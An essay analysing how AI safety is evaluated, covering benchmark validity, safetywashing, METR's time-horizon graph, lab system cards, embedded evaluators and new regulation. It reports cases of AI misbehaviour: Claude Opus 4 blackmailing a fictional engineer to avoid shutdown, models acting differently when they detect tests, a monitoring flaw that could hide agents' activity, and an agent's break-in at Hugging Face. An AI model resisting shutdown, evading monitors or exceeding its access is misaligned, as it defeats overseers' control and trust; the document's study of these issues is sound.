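Contest organisers need a test that a computer can mark, a single number to rank by and some room for improvement. Safety benchmarks often have the first two. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and 186 use a fixed set of questions. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

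Room for improvement varies more. On AIR 2024, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the 20 models that Yu and colleagues list refused between 25.3% and 84.7% of requests overall, so a developer could still advertise a new best score. In the self-harm category, Claude 3 Sonnet had already refused every request, so no later model could beat it.

These counts describe the benchmarks people build, which aren't necessarily the ones that win attention. To show that contest-friendly traits bring recognition, someone would have to compare citations for benchmarks with and without them. The traits could also be common because pass-or-fail marking is cheap. Chu and colleagues found a link between working code and citations, which fits either recognition or cost as the explanation.

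Careful handling of dangerous material doesn't seem to be what attracts citations. Only about two of Chu and colleagues' 31 benchmarks had ethical guidance in their code repositories. JailbreakBench, which is widely cited, published 1,803 responses from successful jailbreaks with no warning in its repository.

A single number also doesn't show how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of sexual requests (80.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.8%), but sexual requests made up 5.93% of the conversations and violent or extremist ones 0.79%. The expected rate of answered requests is therefore 0.194 × 5.93%, or about 1.15%, for the first and 0.152 × 0.79%, or about 0.12%, for the second. (One table in the paper mixes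 up these two categories, but the arithmetic works only with the figures assigned as they are here.) This calculation doesn't account for severity, so the rarer kind may still be worse.

Yu and colleagues also built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and tried to estimate the potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. The inputs are rough, but a public health official would want this kind of estimate. It would be an odd basis for a leaderboard, because a developer could fall in the ranking just by gaining users.

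### How to tell a safety score from a capability score

If a test gives better marks to any stronger model, a developer can present a gain in general capability as progress in safety. This is called safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out which safety benchmarks make it possible:

1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.
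2. They calculated the first principal component, which is a set of weights, one for each benchmark. These weights spread the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible (with the overall size of the weights held fixed). A model's weighted total is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56. This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the matrix.
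3. They expressed each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores, which they call the capabilities correlation.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Here are two invented safety benchmarks, each with the same five models:

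| Capability rank | Safety rank on benchmark X | *d*² | Safety rank on benchmark Y | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 4 | | 22 |

For X, the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, so the capability ranking predicts the safety ranking almost exactly. For Y, it is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1, so capability is almost no help in predicting safety. Ren and colleagues had 26 models. Five are too few for a firm conclusion, since a random order would give 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

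They report correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. For comparison, they found an average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks, and they treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
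| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Power-seeking and harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
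| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, correlated more strongly with capability than capability benchmarks correlate with each other on average. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena, was slightly below that average but well above the 40% line.

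WMDP's result is almost as far from zero as QuALITY's, but in the opposite direction. Both tests depend heavily on what a model knows, but on WMDP that knowledge counts as a danger. WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing because developers can't improve their scores by training a bigger model and have to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 99% confident and right 99% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. When answers are either right or wrong, that penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, so the first model scores 0.25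 and the second 0.0099. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

The same problem occurs within one benchmark, BBQ. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The correlation for these questions was −37.3%. It was 76.8% for the questions that include the answer, which the builders added as a comparison, yet Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported that half as a safety metric.

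### Objections to the correlation test

A property can matter for safety even if it improves along with capability. A doctor who uses a chatbot benefits if it stops inventing drug doses, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties are desirable, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. That is advice about dividing up research effort, and a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell still needs to know whether it invents drug doses.

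A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, since a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but their advice to design benchmarks with low correlations could still reward people for measuring noise.

The correlation also can't show why capability and safety go together. A rich company may train stronger models and also spend more on making them safe, so even a benchmark that measured that safety work perfectly would correlate with capability. Later safety training can't be the whole explanation, though, because TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which haven't had the final training that turns them into chatbots.

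The models are old too, with Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B among the strongest. They varied so widely in ability that a correlation across all of them is weak evidence of how a few leading models would rank today. Some correlations may also have changed sign. One of −31.4% could now be positive if the companies with the most capable models also have the best defences against jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders report the correlation for every new safety benchmark, and that people recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

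Finally, the results depend on a judgment about which tests count as safety benchmarks. The study includes Chatbot Arena, which many people would call a popularity contest, and GPQA, which labs report as a hard science quiz. Safety research would look less confused if the list contained only tests that developers present as evidence of safety.

The paper offers three explanations for safetywashing, all involving reputation or money. People tend to count work by a famous safety researcher or a safety team as safety work, whatever its content. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. And researchers describe capability work as safety work to please funders. Prizes such as SafeBench could strengthen that incentive. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations aren't evidence for them. They show that a developer could pass off a capability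 gain as a safety gain, but not how often this happens or why.

Ren and colleagues also had reputations at stake. Some of them had helped build HarmBench, which did well in their analysis. But Dan Hendrycks, the last author, had also led the work on ETHICS, which did badly.

### Saying what "safe" means

To establish construct validity, a test's builder has to define what the test measures and give reasons or evidence that the score tracks it. The review *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) checked 445 language-model benchmarks for both. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half used a contested definition or none, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence for their validity.

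These figures cover capability benchmarks as well as safety ones. A contested definition is also a much smaller fault than a missing one, because people will probably always disagree about what "harmful" means. If a benchmark's builder states which meaning they chose, readers can at least see what the score leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of their 210 safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and only 72 stated which risks they didn't cover.

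Safety is especially hard to define because it depends on the situation. An insult means something different in a threat than in a history lesson. A benchmark builder who wants to measure hate speech may write prompts, have software rate the replies for toxicity and publish the average rating. Each step makes the score a less direct measure of harm to people. Yu and colleagues point out that a drop in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean users have seen half as much harm.

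Popularity can make it harder to notice that an evaluation doesn't measure what it is meant to. Branford and Kraft describe how RealToxicityPrompts became the accepted test of toxic language. It relies on Perspective API, an automatic rating service that has known biases and will soon shut down. The test's wide use is not evidence that these ratings match what people find hateful.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could get a perfect safety score and still be dangerous. Mathematics exams mostly don't have this problem, because such a model would have no obvious reason to solve an equation differently in a test.

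### METR's time horizon

The best-known number from safety research, METR's time horizon, measures what AI models can do rather than how safe they are. METR evaluates whether AI systems could become dangerous, and one of its concerns is systems that can carry out long projects, including AI research, without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts.

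According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR timed people doing the tasks, then ran each model about eight times on every task. It fitted a curve to the results that gives the chance of success, *p*, for a task of any length. The formula is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

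For example, suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The model then succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. If *k* were 2, the 80% horizon would be a full hour, but the headline figure would still be two hours.

The 2025 paper estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. On a graph, this looked like a simple, steep trend in a unit anyone can understand.

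*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* later appeared at NeurIPS but reached a much wider audience. Epoch AI lists time horizons among its benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues' report, written to inform governments, also describes AI progress in terms of how long tasks take people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says that the paper's graph was for years one of the clearest ways to convey how fast AI was improving, and that well-known forecasts of approaching superintelligence relied on it.

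METR's graph also made a good advertisement. Its line goes up when models can do more, as on any capability leaderboard, so a lab can quote a long time horizon with pride. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, inverted WMDP scores so that more dangerous knowledge gave a lower score.

People also drew conclusions that the data couldn't support. *How to game the METR plot* complained that they were using just 14 tasks to judge when human-level AI would arrive, whether China was catching up and which individual models were better. In January, METR (2026) published a note to correct some misreadings. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for five hours, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25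 minutes.

Errors continued after the note. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) stated that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the paper had reported about seven. The article, which relays an MIT Technology Review report, also notes that people often misinterpreted the plot.

METR has had to keep extending the test. A week after its note, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By March the suite still had no task longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) then estimated that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A published 50% horizon of 12 hours could therefore be under eight. The human times were also uncertain. Correcting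 for that with one approach might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to complete them. If horizons double every seven months, they would grow from 16 hours to about 52 hours in a year. If they double every four months, they would reach 128 hours, and each person METR times would need more than three working weeks per task. METR already uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human times.

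It's hard to say how much of this work METR did because its graph became well known. METR would have needed longer tasks as models improved even if nobody had shared the graph. The notes about misuse are a better sign of recognition's influence, since an obscure measure wouldn't have needed them. They also protect METR's reputation, which would suffer if a forecast built on its graph failed badly. But METR also published figures that made its best-known result look weaker, which an organisation that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do.

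Naam's main criticism is that benchmark builders prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than extrapolations from METR's graph imply. He credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

METR's newest results partly answer him. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on public models' abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

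The evaluation-design task lacks most of what made the original graph easy to spread. METR's researchers have to mark the work themselves, which is slow, and another group might mark it differently. A lab can't run the task privately every night to check whether its next model has improved. These limits make the task harder to optimise for, but also harder to turn into a widely quoted graph.

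## Why do commercial labs publish some safety evaluations and not others?

When a commercial lab releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card (some labs call it a model card), which describes the tests the lab ran and the results. The safety part tends to cover whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. The lab chooses the tests and doesn't list the ones it left out.

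A lab might publish a safety result because it fears worse headlines if a danger comes out later, because it wants to look careful, or because the law requires it. It might also have needed the test for its own decisions, so publishing takes little extra work. Labs with different motives would behave differently when a result is embarrassing, or when nobody outside the lab could find out about it.

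### Three system cards and a checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards from spring 2025. They checked only the benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, using STREAM, a list of what readers need to know to judge such a test, such as how many questions it had, who marked the answers and how well human experts did. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately before all three met to settle disagreements. They also gave the labs a chance to object.

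| | OpenAI's o3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | early version, pick one answer | pick every correct answer | early version, pick one answer |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | answer in the model's own words | part of a larger set | part of a larger set |
| Tests that only this lab reported | two, made with Gryphon Scientific | one by Deloitte, one made with Faculty, two by SecureBio | WMDP |

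The labs used two of the same tests but ran them differently. On the virology test, OpenAI's card gave o3 and its older model o1 the same score, 59%, which suggests that the new model was no more dangerous. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the harder version, where they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote the card, so OpenAI wasn't departing from a known standard. But readers couldn't tell from the card that the easier version might fail to show a difference between the models.

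Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, which makes the model look better by comparison. From the card alone, a reader can learn that the model is better than its predecessors, but not that it may know as much as a specialist.

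Of the study's 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one lab, and eight were met fully. Individual test results met fewer, with OpenAI's ProtocolQA result meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's best result 11 of 23, and Google's best 5 of 19. None of the cards gave an example question, fully described how testers had set up and prompted the model, or stated what result would have changed the lab's conclusion.

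Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards available, so the typical card was probably worse. Their study measures how well the labs described their tests, not whether the tests were any good. It also covers only one kind of danger. All three cards came out before the STREAM checklist, which labs could have adopted since.

Later evidence doesn't suggest much improvement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index that gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, with scores lower than the year before. It also discusses Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the most cooperative release they could observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute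 published its own evaluation. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests behind Anthropic's safety claims.

### Why a lab's own pass mark is hard to compare

Companies run many of their in-house tests to check whether a new model has crossed a threshold set in their own safety frameworks. These frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

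Scores from different labs' in-house tests can't be compared directly, as scores on a shared academic benchmark can. For example, one lab's model might score 60% on a private test of weapons knowledge, where the lab treats 70% as dangerous, while another lab's model scores 55% on a different private test, where that lab treats 50% as dangerous. The first lab would report that its model is below the threshold, and the second that its model has crossed it. Outsiders couldn't tell which model knows more about weapons, because either test may be the easier one.

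Claude Opus 4's card included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues complain that readers can't tell whether it asked for simple facts or detailed planning. The test is also short. If a model gets about half of 33 independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points either way, so one of two equally capable models could easily pass while the other fails.

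The thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development.

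These scores measure the companies' written promises against an ideal that some of the same researchers had proposed, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it is a third as safe as it should be. A more useful benchmark is 54%, which a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. The median score was 18%, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

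A lab can have good reasons to build its own safety test. It knows which dangers its safety framework covers, and public tests may be too easy for its models. But in-house testing also lets the lab avoid an unflattering comparison with a rival, and readers can't tell from the published model card which motive led to the choice.

### What secrecy protects

Some safety information is dangerous to publish. Working jailbreaks would help attackers, as would correct answers to questions about making weapons. Publishing the questions also risks contamination. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose letting independent experts study them in private and publish their conclusions.

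Labs also want to protect trade secrets and avoid legal trouble. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that an evaluator inside a company may learn how it trains its models or overhear its plans. An evaluator's report can also become evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report.

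These reasons explain only some of the gaps in the three system cards. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how human experts scored or how wide the margin of error was. A lab can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. Haste may explain some omissions, since labs sometimes test models under tight deadlines shortly before release. A lab might also omit a human score because the comparison makes the model look alarming, and readers can't tell from the cards whether that or haste was the reason.

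### Harms that outsiders can see

Interviews with developers give more direct evidence about motives. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. They also examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and data labellers' working conditions, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result).

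Developers' average score was 0.77, and outside evaluators' was 2.64. The way Reuel and colleagues gathered sources probably exaggerates this gap. They found outside papers by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was very likely to describe its bias test in detail. A developer's report covers a whole model and got a zero for each subject it skipped.

Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Only about 8% of their reports included anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on energy use and emissions fell from an average of 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models three years later. Developers had measured these things before, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

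One interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said companies concentrate on toxic language because they worry about their reputations. Fear of bad publicity seems to encourage companies to test for toxic language but discourage them from reporting environmental impact. A user who gets an abusive reply can post a screenshot, so a company benefits from finding the problem first. Hardly anyone outside the company knows how much electricity it used to train a model, so it can avoid criticism by saying nothing.

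This would explain the pattern, but a third interviewee pointed out that hate speech is also easier to measure than most of the other subjects, which would explain it too. Staff shortages also matter. Universities that release their own models have fewer customers to lose, yet they scored only slightly better than companies on their release-day reports, at 0.77 against 0.56.

An interviewee from a company said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviewee did not list academic recognition as a reason. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but the interviewee had little to gain by admitting it.

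### Leaving out a report, and publishing bad news

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most advanced). No law required a card at the time. OpenAI could have expected criticism, so neither fear of bad publicity nor the wish to look careful was strong enough to make it publish one. OpenAI may still have run the tests, since a lab can run safety tests for its own use without publishing the results.

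Some of the missing information came from a competitor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how, that summer, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The tests covered flattery, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine human oversight, among other things. Anthropic reported some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, especially around misuse, but found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions well but were weaker at resisting jailbreaks.

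A company that only feared bad publicity would be unlikely to invite its main rival to look for faults in its models and publish them. Testing each other's models let both companies look careful, and it gave them practical information, since a rival's tests may catch problems that their own miss. The risk was also small because, by the time the results came out, both companies had released newer models and could say that these had improved. Examining each other's unreleased models would have been a harder test of their openness.

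Anthropic has also published disturbing results about its own models. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which researchers gave models emails revealing that a fictional man planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The story made headlines and came up in Congress, though most coverage didn't stress that the researchers had blocked the model's milder options until it resorted to blackmail.

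David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the study as proof that researchers can easily steer a model into behaviour that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said he had wanted to teach people about the risks with as shocking a demonstration as possible. Both explanations involve attracting attention, so neither fits a fear of bad publicity. Anthropic has built much of its public image on concern about dangerous AI, so a frightening result can help its reputation in a way it wouldn't help most companies. But if a lab gets alarming headlines for publishing an alarming test, its competitors may decide to keep their own tests private.

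### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through a remote connection, much as a customer would use them. This lets them find out what a model does, but not whether the company would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

Charnock and colleagues describe the first trial, in March 2026. Someone from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon graph, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR found that changing one setting could disguise the agents' activity, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR thought this fault would be hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The trial is the best evidence that internal need matters, because Anthropic learned about a fault it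 could fix.

The second trial followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read much of it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers said these agents' summaries were often wrong or missing key details.

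In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would give outsiders employee-like access too. Altman's reply suggests that a lab doesn't want its main rival to look more careful than it does. But OpenAI also had a practical reason to make the promise, since the Hugging Face incident had slowed its research and cost it a great deal.

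Arguments over the terms began soon afterwards. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

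Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty had also helped Anthropic build one of the safety tests in Claude Opus 4's system card.

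By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to six METR researchers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security companies. One executive welcomed the step but thought six people could examine only a small part of the company, whereas a large bank has teams of resident inspectors.

OpenAI took longer. On 16 November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The terms below come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes the agreements at length.

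| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | six people for four months; OpenAI picks the staff they can speak to |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | narrower than METR had proposed; a second study still under discussion |
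| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's new safety programme falls short of what Altman promised. thezvi notes that the assessors can't access the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

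The agreements contain some protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something that Apollo can't confirm independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, but can say so if OpenAI refuses. Readers may therefore learn that something is missing, which they usually can't from a system card.

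A company gets good publicity when it makes a promise, but the limits appear months later in contracts that far fewer people read about. The wish to look careful therefore explains the labs' pledges better than it explains how they carried them out. During negotiations, the labs had to weigh their public image against trade secrets, staff time and the risk of an embarrassing report. The assessors' first reports should help readers tell these concerns apart. OpenAI's explanation will look sound if it mostly removes technical details that a competitor could use, but if it mostly refuses to confirm accounts of careless behaviour, it is probably protecting its reputation.

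### Evaluators who need permission

Evaluators who want to study a private system have to ask the company they are evaluating for access. Brundage and colleagues say that this access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have first-hand knowledge but also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

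Pressure on an evaluator can be implicit. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report, the lab can choose another one next time, and an evaluator with only two or three possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. By contrast, an academic group that tests a public model can criticise any lab because it doesn't need that lab's help for its next paper.

Labs also depend on evaluators' reputations. A favourable report does little to persuade readers who think the evaluator always writes favourable reports, so a lab that wants to look careful has to hire an evaluator known for independence. The few organisations with both that reputation and the necessary skills therefore have some bargaining power. They would have more if they agreed on minimum terms and all refused work that didn't meet them. But labs could still hire large consultancies, which depend less on their standing among AI safety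 researchers.

Funding makes the problem worse. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that evaluators lack a viable way to pay for their work. An evaluator paid by the lab has a reason to please it. Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own funding, but those organisations would have to raise it elsewhere.

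Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Whoever is right, other employees may well say less to evaluators in future.

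An evaluator with complete access to a model could still fail to predict what it will do after release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the exact settings tested.

### Where rules now apply

EU rules can require a company to run a safety test without requiring it to publish the result. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

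California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Illinois's law, SB 315, requires more outside scrutiny. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

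These laws make it risky for companies to stay silent in some cases, but they could also encourage vague promises, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing development can almost never be shown to have broken its word. Vague promises also make it easier to pass an audit against the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, although they don't show that fear of fines was the reason.

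In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Their main reason to comply is that people would notice if they didn't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for the accord, so the accord may have helped turn a broad promise into signed contracts. It may also have given OpenAI an easier promise to meet than Altman's, because it doesn't mention employee-like access.

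California sued OpenAI the same week as the announcement. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit can't be why it sought assessors. But the lawsuit gives every lab a new reason to be careful about what it writes down. A frank internal report can help engineers fix a problem and later help a prosecutor prove that the company knew about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend limited legal protection for audits done in good faith.

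### Should a conference demand the evidence?

Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to set its own rule. If a paper claims that an advanced model is safe enough to release, or that its safeguards are adequate, the researchers would have to list each such claim and the evidence behind it. They would also have to state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. The proposal offers three levels of disclosure:

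1. **Public.** The researchers release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and the paper can make its claim at full strength.
2. **Controlled.** If publication would be dangerous, a small confidential panel examines the material. The paper can still make a strong claim, with qualifications.
3. **Restricted.** If even a panel can't see the material, the paper can mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe.

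This proposal is a sensible answer to the usual argument for secrecy. A lab can still withhold a list of dangerous questions, but it can't ask readers to accept a strong conclusion based on them. In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to the form that authors already fill in. A trial of a confidential panel would follow, with five to seven reviewers and at most five papers a year.

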